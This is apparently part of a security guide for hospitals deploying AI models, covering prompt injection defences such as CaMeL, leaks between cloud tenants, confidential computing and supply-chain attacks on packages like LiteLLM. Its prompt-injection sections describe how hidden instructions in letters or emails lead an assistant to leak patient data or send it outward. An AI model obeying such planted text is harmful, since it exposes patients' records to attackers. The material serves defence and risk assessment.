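Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May. Customers had nothing to install, but they depended entirely on Microsoft for the fix until then. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers.

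EchoLeak sent data out through an easily overlooked route: the employee's own device, which loaded an image in the assistant's answer. Bonn's hospital runs its model in a network segment with no route to the outside, but that wouldn't stop an attack like EchoLeak if the doctors' browsers loaded images from the model's answers.

### Teaching models to resist

Developers train models to ignore injected instructions, and the results have improved quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to indirect injections rose from 96.23% to 99.79% in the company's own automated test, which means the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 withstood every attack in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against it 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus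 4.8.

These are large improvements, but an attacker can keep trying. If each email had a 0.21% chance of success and the attempts were independent, 1,000 emails would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, repetition seems to help attackers less than that. VentureBeat reports that when an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, operated a computer through its screen, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. At that rate, 200 independent attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once, but the measured figure was 78.6%, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, none of the 200 attempts against the same model succeeded. A hospital should therefore look for results from a setting like its own.

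A perfect score is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that failed in 2% of browser scenarios would still have about a 7% chance of passing 129 in a row. According to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that developers may never fully solve prompt injection.

Filters that scan incoming text or outgoing answers add some protection, and Guo and Tomlinson recommend them to "reduce the likelihood" of an attack. In tests, attackers who adjusted their attempts to the defence have defeated many such filters.

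### Separating instructions from data

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, is designed to limit the consequences if a model is fooled. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes CaMeL's two main ideas as using two separate models and labeling data from untrusted sources.

Suppose a doctor asks the assistant to send a test result to the specialist named in a letter. The first model receives only the doctor's request and writes a short program that reads the letter, finds the specialist's address, and sends the result there. A second model, which can't use any tools, reads the letter and extracts the address. An instruction hidden in the letter can't add a step to the program, because the first model never reads the letter.

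The attacker could still put a false address in the letter. CaMeL therefore labels each piece of data with its source. Before the program sends anything, ordinary software compares the labels with the hospital's policy. If the policy allows patient data to go only to addresses from the hospital's directory, the software blocks the message.

This protection makes the assistant less useful. The first model has to plan the whole task before it sees any results. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that developers first had to describe the exact format of every tool's output, since the model otherwise couldn't write a working program. That is a modest, one-time job, but strict policies are a bigger drawback. When *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with its policy checks on, it blocked every attack, but its usefulness fell sharply. With the checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded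 on one of the models. The paper also reports that another design, RANDORI, achieved nearly the same security with no loss of usefulness, so the approach may not require that loss.

The protection also depends on the quality of the policy. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested CaMeL against attacks that plant false data instead of instructions. In CaMeL's normal mode, 23.1% of the attacks succeeded. A strict mode, which also tracks indirect influences between pieces of data, stopped them all. However, the paper warns that complete policies are much harder to write for real workplaces than for a test.

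Tracing data to its source does not help when the user has told the assistant to trust that source. If a user asks the assistant to pay whatever bill is in a document, whoever wrote the document decides where the money goes, even if software can trace the account number to the document.

### Closing the way out

An organisation can also accept that injections will sometimes succeed and block the routes they could use to send data out. The assistant's display can leave out external links and images, and its server can block outbound connections except to a short list of internal systems. Users then lose clickable web sources, which matters little for questions about a patient's chart.

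Assistants that send email can't work this way. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that once email is allowed, an injected instruction can make the assistant send sensitive data in a plausible message. Checking each action can reduce this risk. *AGENTCAP* places fixed software between the agent and its tools to check both the action and where its details came from. In controlled tests, it blocked every unauthorised action and allowed every legitimate one.

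The assistant can also ask the user to confirm before it sends anything. Guo and Tomlinson want a person to give final approval for critical actions in an AI data centre, and the same rule suits an email that contains patient data. Confirmation works only if the request shows the real recipient and the full content, and if requests are rare. Someone who approves 50 harmless messages a day may not read the next one. Confirmation wouldn't have stopped EchoLeak, because loading an image didn't require approval.

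### Guarantees and better odds

Only defences outside the model can give guarantees, and each guarantee is narrow. A correct permission check before text enters the prompt guarantees that the model can't reveal a retrieved document the user isn't allowed to read. It doesn't protect the documents the user is allowed to read, which are the ones an attacker can steal through prompt injection. Blocking every outside connection, including those from the user's screen, guarantees that an injected instruction can't send these documents over the network. CaMeL and similar designs guarantee that data moves only as the policy permits, provided the policy is complete and the software has no flaws.

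Trained resistance, filters, permission decisions by a model and human confirmation only reduce the chance of a leak. They are still worth having, especially for assistants that must read outside email and send replies, because none of the three conditions can be removed entirely in that case. A hospital whose assistant only answers questions about charts has an easier choice. It can check permissions in the database and block every channel for sending data outside. A successful injection could then still produce a wrong answer, but it couldn't send the chart to a stranger.

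## Can customers who share machines see each other's data?

A hospital that rents computing power usually shares the machines with other customers, and engineers call each customer a tenant. Tenants normally can't open each other's files, but researchers have found ways for one tenant to read another's leftover data, confirm guesses about another's prompts or take over the whole machine. Providers have fixed many of these flaws, though some fixes are only partial.

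### What tenants share

A hospital that bought an accelerator to ask a model a few hundred questions a day would pay full price for a chip that sat idle most of the time. Cloud companies therefore run many customers' jobs on the same chips. Guo and Tomlinson note that cloud companies may even rent out fractions of one accelerator. Customers who only send prompts to a commercial model also share its servers.

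| Layer | What tenants share | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator memory | The same memory chips, in turn or at once | One tenant reads what another left behind, or alters it |
| Prompt cache | Stored calculations for the beginnings of prompts | A fast answer reveals that someone else sent the same text |
| Drivers and containers | The host's operating system and the software that runs the accelerator | A flaw gives one tenant control of the host |
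| Network | Cables, routers and Wi-Fi | The size and timing of encrypted messages hint at their subject |

### Data left in memory

When a program finishes, its data stays in memory until something overwrites it. In January 2024, the security company Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw in graphics processors from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. These chips have a small, fast store beside the processing cores, called local memory, and didn't clear it between programs. In the company's demonstration, a second program on the same machine read what a chatbot's calculations had left there. On one AMD card, it collected about 181 megabytes per question, enough to reconstruct the answer.

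Clearing the memory before the next program starts fixes the flaw, and the manufacturers released or announced updates. Clearing is quick, since a chip that can write two terabytes a second overwrites 80 gigabytes in 0.04 seconds. Trail of Bits didn't find the flaw in NVIDIA's chips, which many commercial AI services use, but Guo and Tomlinson still list uncleared accelerator memory as a danger in 2026.

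### Fast answers that confirm a guess

Clearing memory doesn't help with data that a service keeps on purpose. Many services store the key-value cache after answering so they can skip part of the work when a later prompt begins with the same text. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) reports that OpenAI charges 90% less for cached input tokens on its GPT-5 models.

*Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains why sharing stored text between customers can leak data. The software looks up the text by a code computed from the text alone, so one customer's prompt can match another's. Suppose a clinic's software begins every prompt with the same template, followed by the patient's name. Another customer who knows the template could send it with a neighbour's name and time the reply. An unusually fast reply would suggest that the clinic had recently asked about that neighbour.

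In September and October 2024, Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 commercial providers for *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025). They compared response times for 250 new random prompts and 250 prompts that shared their first 95% with a prompt from another account, at a cost of less than $10 per test. They detected caching at eight providers, and at seven of these, including OpenAI, at least one service shared its cache among all customers.

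The team couldn't reconstruct unknown prompts word by word. A single wrong token ends the match, and each guess enters the cache, which spoils a second measurement. The leak therefore mainly lets an attacker confirm a guess, which is still serious if the guess is a patient's name. At least five providers made changes after the researchers warned them.

Fahey tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks a year later and found no sharing between accounts. But sharing did occur when requests went through OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards prompts to many providers under its own credentials, so all of its users look like one customer to the provider. At Groq, every test request matched text from a different OpenRouter user, while at OpenAI 4.8% did. The sharing stopped when users supplied their own keys for the provider. *KeyPooling* (2026) describes the same problem in other relays, so a hospital that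 uses a gateway should use its own keys.

Separation can also fail inside the provider's system. vLLM, a widely used program for running models, can mix a different secret value, called a salt, into each tenant's cache lookup codes so that identical texts from different tenants no longer match. The salt is off by default. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving*, found that the salt stopped working when several servers shared a cache store, because the store did not use it. They also found a commercial service whose documentation describes a cache with no isolation between customers. *Agent-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks on Non-Prefix KV Cache in RAG* (2026) reports a similar leak in systems that cache retrieved documents and recommends a separate cache area for each tenant.

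### Can a provider share the cache and hide the speed?

Several researchers have tried to keep the efficiency of a shared cache while hiding which answers it speeds up. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) shows why this is difficult. When a server skips work for one request, every request waiting behind it finishes sooner. An attacker can therefore send small requests around a test prompt and time those instead, which works even if the server delays its answer to the test prompt.

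On one server running at up to half its capacity, an attacker could use a single test to detect whether a text of at least 256 tokens was in the cache. The attacker judged the text to be cached at least 98 percentage points more often when it was than when it wasn't. The provider would have had to add random delays averaging between 0.15 and 4.9 seconds to every response to cut that difference to 10 points on an idle server. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) proposes a defence with less overhead that restricts sharing only after one tenant reuses another's text, but Sun and Xiao could still detect that first reuse almost perfectly.

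The attack works only if the attacker knows the text they are testing for and no other request arrives during a window of at least 22 milliseconds. With ten other requests a second on the same server, about one attempt in five would fail because of the second condition alone.

Sun and Xiao recommend a separate salt for every group that needs protection from the others. Such a group may be a single team within a hospital. They also prove that a customer can't benefit from other customers' cached text without some risk of a leak.

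Researchers disagree about how much efficiency is lost when users have separate caches. *CachePrune* (2026) warns that ending sharing between users removes most of the efficiency gains, while Gu and colleagues expect many of the gains to remain because different users' prompts seldom begin with the same long text. The loss probably depends on the service. A hospital that asks ten questions about one chart loses little because it can reuse its own cache each time, but the loss is much greater for a service whose customers all ask about the same public documents. For patient data, separate caches are worth the extra computing.

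### What encrypted traffic reveals

Far more people share a customer's network than share the server. Encryption hides the text of a message but not its size or arrival time. Chat services usually send an answer in small pieces as the model generates it, so someone on the same Wi-Fi or at an internet provider can record a pattern of sizes and times that depends on the words.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) asked 28 commercial models whether money laundering is legal, using 100 different wordings mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers to recognise the money-laundering conversations from the encrypted traffic, and scored each classifier on the share of these conversations it found and the share of its alarms that were right. For 17 models, the best score was above 97% of the maximum.

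The two Microsoft researchers also projected what would happen if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned the topic. They estimated that, for the same number of models, an eavesdropper could find a fifth of the target conversations without any false alarms. The test is too small to support that estimate. A classifier that made no mistakes on the 11,716 unrelated questions could still have a true error rate of about one in 3,900. At that rate, it would raise about 13 false alarms for every conversation it correctly identified.

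The researchers tested three defences on versions of GPT-4o mini:

| Defence | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Padding each message with text of random length | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Adding dummy messages, which typically doubles or triples the traffic | 98.1% | 93.3% |

OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft introduced protections between August and October 2025, but some other providers declined. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) concludes that, with padding on the company's Azure cloud, the attack is no longer a practical risk. Microsoft is assessing its own service, however, and the scores above show that some information still leaks. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* found no indication that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory.

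Newer work suggests that the problem extends to models that customers run themselves. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, ran ten downloadable models on their own server. Using only the traffic, they sorted prompts into the correct one of six categories 76.7% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing. For groups of agents, they identified the kind of task, such as clinical reasoning or contract analysis, with up to 90.7% accuracy. The possible answers came from a fixed list, which made the task easier than real surveillance.

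An organisation that runs its own model therefore shouldn't assume its software includes the commercial providers' padding. It can also turn off streaming so that the whole answer arrives at once. This hides the pattern of individual pieces but not the total length, and doctors wait longer for the first word.

### Escaping from a container

A container packages a program with the files it needs and keeps it apart from other programs, but all containers on a machine use the same operating system. In July 2025, Wiz disclosed CVE-2025-23266, a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to accelerators. The toolkit ran a set-up program with administrator rights on the host, and that program accepted settings from the tenant's container. Wiz showed that a malicious tenant could supply these settings in a three-line file and run their own code outside the container.

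Whoever controls the host may be able to read every other tenant's data and models on that machine. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit, which operators could install as an ordinary update. To limit the damage from the next such flaw, a provider can run each tenant's containers in a separate virtual machine, which has its own operating system. An intruder who escapes the container must then escape the virtual machine too. Guo and Tomlinson warn that this is also possible, but it normally requires a second flaw.

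### Changing a neighbour's memory

Some attacks alter data instead of reading it. Memory stores each bit as a tiny electric charge. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program accesses one row of memory cells very rapidly, which can disturb the charges in neighboring rows and flip bits from 0 to 1 or 1 to 0. *GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated the attack on NVIDIA's A6000, a workstation graphics card that some clouds also offer. The researchers used it to change a model's weights, which made the model less accurate.

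That attack changed about 16 bits per gigabyte. The attack in *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) changed more than 114,000 per gigabyte on the same type of card with error correction off. Error correction, which NVIDIA had recommended as the main defence, repairs one wrong bit in a group of 16 bytes and detects two, but the new attack can change two or three bits in the same group.

With error correction on, the attack crashed the card about once an hour. If each restart takes 20 minutes, the machine is unavailable almost a quarter of the time. Lin and colleagues also took control of the host computer, after four days of preparation and less than two minutes of attack. The machine had no other tenants, so they didn't steal a neighbour's data, but control of a shared host would make that possible.

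The researchers found no changed bits on the newer workstation cards they tested, or on those with high-bandwidth memory, which is common in large AI data centres. The danger is therefore greatest for customers who rent older and cheaper cards. Three of the four vulnerable cards in the study were in a cloud that didn't let customers turn on error correction. A buyer should ask which memory a card uses and whether error correction is on. Operators can also watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, although the card's counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors.

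### Which remedies are worth their cost?

The table lists the main remedies roughly from weakest to strongest. Each protects against different leaks, so a stronger one doesn't always replace a weaker one.

| Remedy | What it protects against | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding traffic | Makes a conversation's subject harder to infer | Some clues in size and timing | More network traffic |
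| Clearing memory | Leftovers from earlier jobs | Attacks while jobs run side by side | A fraction of a second per job |
| Separate caches | Guesses about other tenants' prompts | Users whom a gateway merges into one account | Repeated work on text that tenants have in common |
| Hardware partitions | Direct access to another tenant's part of the chip | Flaws in the driver or host | Unused capacity in each partition |
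| Dedicated machines | Other tenants' code on the same machine | Traffic analysis and the operator's own access | Idle hours |

The first three measures are cheap enough to require for any sensitive data. Hardware partitions cost more but let several tenants use one accelerator at the same time. NVIDIA's larger data-centre chips can be divided into up to seven partitions, each with its own cores and memory. The partitions still share a host, so a container escape could expose all of them.

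Whether a dedicated machine is worth its price depends largely on how much the customer would use it. Suppose an accelerator costs $4 an hour, shared or not. Renting it all year costs about $35,000, but a hospital that needs it for two hours a day would pay only about $2,900 for shared use. If a breach would cost $10 million, the dedicated machine is worth the extra $32,000 only if it lowers the yearly chance of a breach by at least 0.32 percentage points. For a hospital that uses the machine 20 hours a day, the extra cost falls to about $5,800 and the threshold to 0.06 percentage points. The experiments show that these attacks are possible but not how often they happen, so each hospital has to judge how much a dedicated machine would reduce its risk.

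The risk also depends on whether other tenants can run their own programs, as they can on a rented machine. Container escapes and Rowhammer attacks require this. A dedicated machine makes sense for renters if their data is highly sensitive and they would keep the machine busy most of the day. A hospital with occasional large jobs can instead rent a whole machine for a few hours and have the provider clear it before and afterwards. Customers of a commercial model can normally send only prompts, so separate caches and padded traffic address most of the risk from other customers at a much lower price than a dedicated machine.

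## Can data be hidden from the operator of the machines that process it?

Renting a dedicated machine keeps a hospital's data away from other customers, but the company that runs the machine can still read it. Confidential computing uses hardware to block most of that access. The data stays in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area that the processor isolates and encrypts so that even the machine's administrators can't look inside. On current AI chips, this slows a well-configured service by only a few percent. However, researchers showed in 2025 that attaching cheap equipment to the server can defeat the protection.

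### From start-up to deletion

Suppose a hospital wants to send a patient's chart to a model on a rented server. The server has an Intel processor with TDX, Intel's technology for protecting a whole virtual machine, and NVIDIA accelerators in confidential mode. The exchange has six steps:

1. **Measured start-up.** As the protected virtual machine starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of the software it loads, called a measurement. Changing even one character of the software changes the fingerprint.
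2. **Attestation.** The hospital's software sends the server a random number. The processor returns a report that contains this number, the measurement and an encryption key, and signs it with a key that the chip maker vouches for. The accelerator signs a report of its own. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old report.
3. **Check.** The hospital's software verifies the signatures and compares the measurement with a list of approved software.
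4. **Release.** If everything matches, the hospital encrypts the chart so that only the TEE can decrypt it, and sends it. Otherwise it sends nothing.
5. **Encrypted path.** The processor and the accelerator encrypt everything that passes between them. If the model needs several accelerators, they also encrypt their traffic with one another.
6. **Deletion.** The software in the TEE erases the chart after answering. If the server uses a new random disk key at each restart, anything left on the disk becomes unreadable.

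The model's owner can protect the weights in the same way, by releasing their decryption key only after the check. Confidential computing can therefore ease the conflict between the data's owner, the model's owner and the operator.

### What the hospital still has to trust

An attestation report identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe. If the approved program copies charts into a log, it will do so inside the TEE as well, so someone has to read the program before approving it.

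The hospital also has to trust the chip makers, whose designs enforce the isolation and whose certificates authenticate the reports. It has to trust the program that checks the reports, too. If doctors reach the model through the operator's web page, the operator supplies the checking code and could send them a version that approves every report. Software that the hospital installs itself avoids this problem.

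Some risks remain even if all these parties are honest. The operator can switch the machine off. Encrypted traffic may still reveal a conversation's subject to anyone watching the network. A TEE doesn't help if the assistant inside it follows instructions hidden in a letter it reads.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple built Private Cloud Compute (PCC) for requests that need a larger model than an iPhone can run. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the original design, which uses servers with Apple's own chips. Administrators can't log in to these servers remotely, and only a fixed set of pre-approved statistics and log entries can leave them. A protected part of the chip guards the decryption keys.

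Apple records the fingerprint of every software version in a public log, and nobody can remove an entry without being noticed. An iPhone encrypts its request only for servers whose attested software appears in this log. If Apple ran a special version to spy on a few users, it would have to list that version publicly, or their phones would not send it data. But Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish the software behind an entry, so a harmful version could run for that long before outsiders could examine it.

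Apple also planned for attackers who get physical access to a server. It takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing it, and an outside observer monitors the checks when servers arrive at the data centre. A relay run by another company hides the phone's network address, and the phone encrypts each request so that only a small group of servers can decrypt it.

Suppose there were 10,000 servers, each phone encrypted each request so that 30 of them could decrypt it, and an attacker controlled one server. The attacker could decrypt about 0.3% of any one person's requests. Because the routing information doesn't identify the user, the attacker couldn't steer a chosen person's requests to that server. The text of a request might still reveal who wrote it.

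SecurityWeek's *Apple Opens Private Cloud Compute for Public Security Inspection* reports that Apple has also released a detailed security guide and a virtual laboratory for outside researchers. One researcher used the laboratory to find a serious flaw, according to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026). The flaw, in the program that sets up a server as it starts, let an attacker write files with full administrator rights and redirect the server's operating data to another machine. A function that should have validated part of the configuration was empty.

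Apple paid $150,000 for the discovery. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026) records that an attacker would have needed a privileged position on the network and that release 5E290.3 fixed the flaw. The flaw was in Apple's own published software, so checking that the software was genuine couldn't have revealed it. It came to light because publication allowed an outsider to study the software.

Apple also publishes quarterly reports from an independent auditor. They cover how Apple prepares, verifies and protects the servers, but the auditor gives no opinion on the AI services.

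### Apple's move to Google's data centres

In June 2026, Apple began extending PCC to machines it doesn't own. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes servers in Google's cloud that combine NVIDIA accelerators, Intel processors with TDX, and Google's Titan security chip. NVIDIA says the accelerators are from its Blackwell generation. PCC also still runs on servers with Apple's own chips.

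In the original system, Apple designed the chips, wrote the software and ran the service. Google now operates some of the machines, and Apple has to keep users' data from it, which is a harder test of confidential computing. The system also relies on trusting more companies. To limit that risk, Apple requires attestation to rest on at least two independent vendors wherever a compromised component could leak user data, so a thief who stole one vendor's signing key shouldn't be able to pass off a fake server as genuine. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of every Google machine in the system.

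Apple supplements TEEs with other protections. The machine's underlying software must also follow Apple's rules on published software and administrator access, and Apple keeps the attested keys in a separate virtual machine that receives no outside input. According to the announcement, these protections would gradually reach their full extent during a preview over the summer, so the first servers did not yet have them in full.

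### Google's Private AI Compute

Google announced a similar service for its own users in November 2025. Google's *Private AI Compute* says the service runs Gemini models on TPUs, accelerators that Google designs. A Google technical brief describes the TPU platform's protection as "comparable to a typical TEE". The trusted servers run only attested software and check one another before exchanging users' data. Administrators have no access to the running programs. The Hacker News (2025) adds that relays run by other companies hide users' network addresses and anonymous tokens keep a user's login separate from the request.

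Google hired the security company NCC Group to review the system. According to NCC Group (2025), ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the work, including 15 on the public report. They reviewed the overall architecture and selected parts, including the attestation code, the relay and the transparency log (T-Log). They found that, under certain conditions, someone could identify users by timing traffic through the relay. Google considered the risk low because traffic from many users makes such timing unreliable. That argument would be much weaker for a hospital that used the same design for only 50 doctors.

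The two companies' outside reviews have different strengths. NCC Group's consultants could read source code that the public may never see, but they examined only certain parts as they were in 2025. Outside researchers can keep examining new versions of Apple's software, though mostly as compiled programs, because Apple publishes only part of the source code.

Neither service lets a hospital install its own model, but it can build something similar by renting confidential virtual machines with accelerators from the large cloud companies.

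### How much speed is lost?

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, compared the same server with and without protection:

| Work on NVIDIA B200 accelerators | Speed lost |
|---|---|
| Inference on one accelerator, patched software | Under 1% |
| Inference on four | About 1.5% |
| Inference on eight | About 3% |
| Inference on one, standard software | 34–39% |
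| Training on eight | 10–13% |

The multiplications run at almost full speed, and nearly all the lost time goes into communication. Encryption adds about 12 microseconds to each job that the processor sends to the accelerator. One widely used program sent about 185 jobs for each round of tokens, which added more than 2 milliseconds to a round that normally took 4.5. Software can avoid most of this delay by bundling the jobs. The worst results in the table came from a program that had to wait for each token to return before continuing.

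The best results are for services that write long answers, but a hospital's assistant often reads a long chart and writes a short answer. With 32,000 tokens of input and 256 of output, one model lost 14.5% of its performance when the accelerators shared part of each layer's work. Another model lost only 1.9% when the work was split in a way that needed less communication. Both tests had some speed-ups turned off, so normal losses would probably be smaller, but a hospital should test with its own charts before deciding how many machines to rent.

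For an accelerator that costs $35,000 a year, a 3% loss adds about $1,100 to the cost of the same work, and a 35% loss adds almost $19,000. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field that has an interest in low figures. They measured only speed, not whether the protection works.

Results were less favourable on the previous generation of accelerator, which Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) tested in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. Total output fell by 15% for a small model and 17% for a larger one. (The paper gives 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the difference by the slower speed.) Users waited 22% and 28% longer for the first token. Since software settings alone made such a large difference on the B200, it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the newer chip.

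### Attacks with access to the server

A server's main memory sits on modules outside the processor. The processor encrypts protected data before sending it there, but anyone who can open the server can reach the connection between the two. In 2025, researchers built three devices that plug in between the processor and a memory module. A team led from KU Leuven in Belgium built Battering RAM, and researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University in the US built WireTap and TEE.fail.

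| Attack | Memory | Cost of equipment | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4, an older type | About $50 | Protected data on Intel servers; it also undermined attestation on AMD servers |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | An Intel key for signing attestation reports |
| TEE.fail | DDR5, the current type | Under $1,000 | Secret keys from newer Intel and AMD servers, including some attestation keys |

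The attackers also needed control of the server's ordinary software. WireTap and TEE.fail exploit how these processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so repeated patterns remain visible.

Stealing an attestation key is worse than reading one chart because the thief can sign a false report for an unprotected machine anywhere, and clients will accept the report and send their data. TEE.fail also used this method to defeat the attestation of NVIDIA's accelerators without breaking into the accelerators themselves.

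Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks of this kind lie outside their threat model, the set of attackers that a product should withstand. This accurately describes their products, but it leaves a serious gap, because the operator that a TEE should keep out also has the easiest physical access. A TEE still protects well against a remote intruder who has stolen an administrator's password, or a curious administrator who never enters the server room. To guard against an operator willing to tamper with its own hardware, the hospital has to rely on contracts, inspections and records of which machines are genuine.

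The draft SL5 standard for protecting model weights from states identifies the same gap. Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks, and that Blackwell accelerators depend on the processor's TEE to isolate their memory and verify their code. An attacker who breaks the processor's protection may therefore also get around the accelerator's. The draft calls for accelerators that control access to their own memory and resist tampering, and cites Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that doesn't need to trust the processor.

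In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 specialists to rank possible improvements in AI security. The specialists placed confidential computing fourth in importance and a tamper-proof hardware module for model weights eighth. Some of the researchers work for a company that sells AI security services.

### A proposal to tie weights to approved machines

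When a developer lets a bank or hospital run its model in the customer's own data centre, the developer loses control of the weight files. In September 2026, the company OPAQUE proposed a standard to address this, the Weight Custody Manifest. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that the weights stay encrypted until the customer's machine passes an attestation check against conditions signed by the developer. A key server then releases the decryption key to that machine, and the developer can withdraw access later.

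Nobody outside OPAQUE has shown that this works on real hardware. The company says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. All 91 checks in the public test suite use artificial attestation reports, and the suite skips the cryptographic check of the accelerator. The proposal also can't distinguish a genuine attestation key from one a thief has extracted from a chip. This matters a lot here because the developer distrusts the customer, who owns the server and can take as long as they like to open it.

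### Computing without decrypting

Two mathematical methods hide data without relying on a protected chip. With homomorphic encryption, the hospital encrypts its numbers, the operator computes on the encrypted numbers without ever having the key, and the hospital decrypts the result. The data stays hidden as long as the hospital keeps its key secret and nobody solves the mathematical problem behind the encryption.

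Multi-party computation splits the data among several servers. To hide the number 37, a hospital could send 112 to one server and −75 to another. If each server multiplies its share by 3, they get 336 and −225, which add up to 111, or 3 × 37. Neither server can work out the original number from its own share. But if the operators combine their shares, they can read everything, so they should be independent companies with no reason to cooperate.

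Weighted sums are easy to compute this way, but a language model also has steps that aren't weighted sums. For those steps, the servers in multi-party computation have to exchange many messages, and homomorphic encryption needs approximations that take a lot of computation. In 2023, a system called PUMA took about five minutes to produce one token with a model of seven billion weights, using three servers without accelerators. At that speed, an answer of 200 tokens would take almost 17 hours. Newer systems are faster, but Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box*, still say that homomorphic encryption takes too much computation to be practical for large cloud models.

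Homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation are both practical for small, fixed calculations. Apple uses homomorphic encryption to let iPhones look up an unknown caller without revealing the number to the lookup service. Hospitals could use multi-party computation to count their patients with a rare disease without showing one another their records. Neither method, in its basic form, proves that the operator ran the right calculation, so a client may also need a way to check the result.

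### Talaria, a hybrid

Huang and colleagues propose a compromise called Talaria. It keeps the prompt in a TEE that the client controls and sends the multiplications by the model's weights to ordinary accelerators, which receive only masked numbers. Suppose a weight is 3, the private number is 5 and the TEE adds a random mask of 7. The accelerator receives 12 and returns 12 × 3 = 36. The TEE subtracts the mask's contribution, 7 × 3 = 21, and gets the correct result, 15.

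The TEE needs the product of the mask and the weight, 21, without having access to the weight. Before the first prompt, it has the accelerator multiply a set of standard masks by the weights, and it stores the results. It later makes each new mask by secretly mixing the standard ones, and it mixes the stored results in the same way to get the new mask's product with the weights.

In the tests, an attack that recovered over 97% of the tokens in unprotected prompts recovered an average of 1.34% when Talaria protected them, and the model's answers did not change. But these were existing attacks, and a new one could exploit a weakness in the masks. The operator knows the standard masks, which are fewer than the numbers representing each token. In the smallest case, two private numbers share the single standard mask (1, 1). Every mixture then adds the same amount to both numbers, so the operator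 can still calculate the difference between them. With thousands of numbers, the operator could similarly calculate whatever part of the data the masks can't cover.

The weights also have less mathematical protection than the paper suggests. The TEE holds the numbers from before and after each multiplication, and anyone who collected enough of these pairs could solve for the weights. Talaria prevents this by allowing only approved software in the TEE. It also assumes that the operator follows the protocol and does not tamper with the hardware. An operator who tapped the TEE's memory might be able to read the prompt.

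## How can tampered code, models and data be kept out?

Attestation can show that a server runs exactly the software its owner approved, but it doesn't help if someone tampered with that software before approval. An AI platform takes in code packages, model files, datasets, firmware and chips from outside. Malicious content in any of these can get past defences against intruders because the platform's own staff install it.

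### Packages of code

Developers write most AI software in Python and build much of it from ready-made packages, which they download from the Python Package Index (PyPI). A package usually needs other packages, called dependencies, which the installer fetches automatically.

In December 2022, someone used this automation to attack PyTorch, a widely used set of tools for training models. PyTorch's developers kept a dependency called torchtriton on their own download site. The attacker uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, and installers gave PyPI's copy priority. For about five days, people who installed the daily test version of PyTorch on Linux also got malware. It collected login keys and other files, but did not affect the stable version.

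Attackers have since hijacked genuine packages. The most serious documented case of 2026 involves LiteLLM, an open-source AI gateway that connects to more than 100 models and often stores their access keys. The attackers first compromised Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used. This exposed LiteLLM's publishing token for PyPI, according to an advisory reproduced by Openwall (2026). On 24 March, two malicious versions of LiteLLM appeared on PyPI. Willison (2026) points out in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that installing the second version was enough to trigger the theft, even if nobody used LiteLLM afterwards.

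*Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* reports that the malware took keys to servers and cloud accounts, database passwords and keys to AI services. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads in the two and a half hours before the site blocked the versions. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack* reports that the security firms CloudSEK and Hudson Rock traced stolen credentials to more than 2,500 organisations, including Cisco, Samsung and the London Stock Exchange Group. An independent researcher found that some of the keys still worked in August, nearly five months later, though this doesn't prove that anyone used them to break in.

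### A malicious release with a valid signature

After the March attack, LiteLLM adopted trusted publishing, in which a project's official release system receives a short-lived token for each release. This leaves no permanent publishing token to steal. In October, an attacker took over the release system itself.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), LiteLLM's own account, traces the attack to a master key that staff accidentally published in May. They removed the file containing it but forgot to revoke the key. On 10 October, the attacker used the key to enter an internal tool and steal a token with full rights over LiteLLM's source code. The attacker then stole two engineers' tokens, pointed the release system at a malicious copy of the code, started a release with one token and approved it with another.

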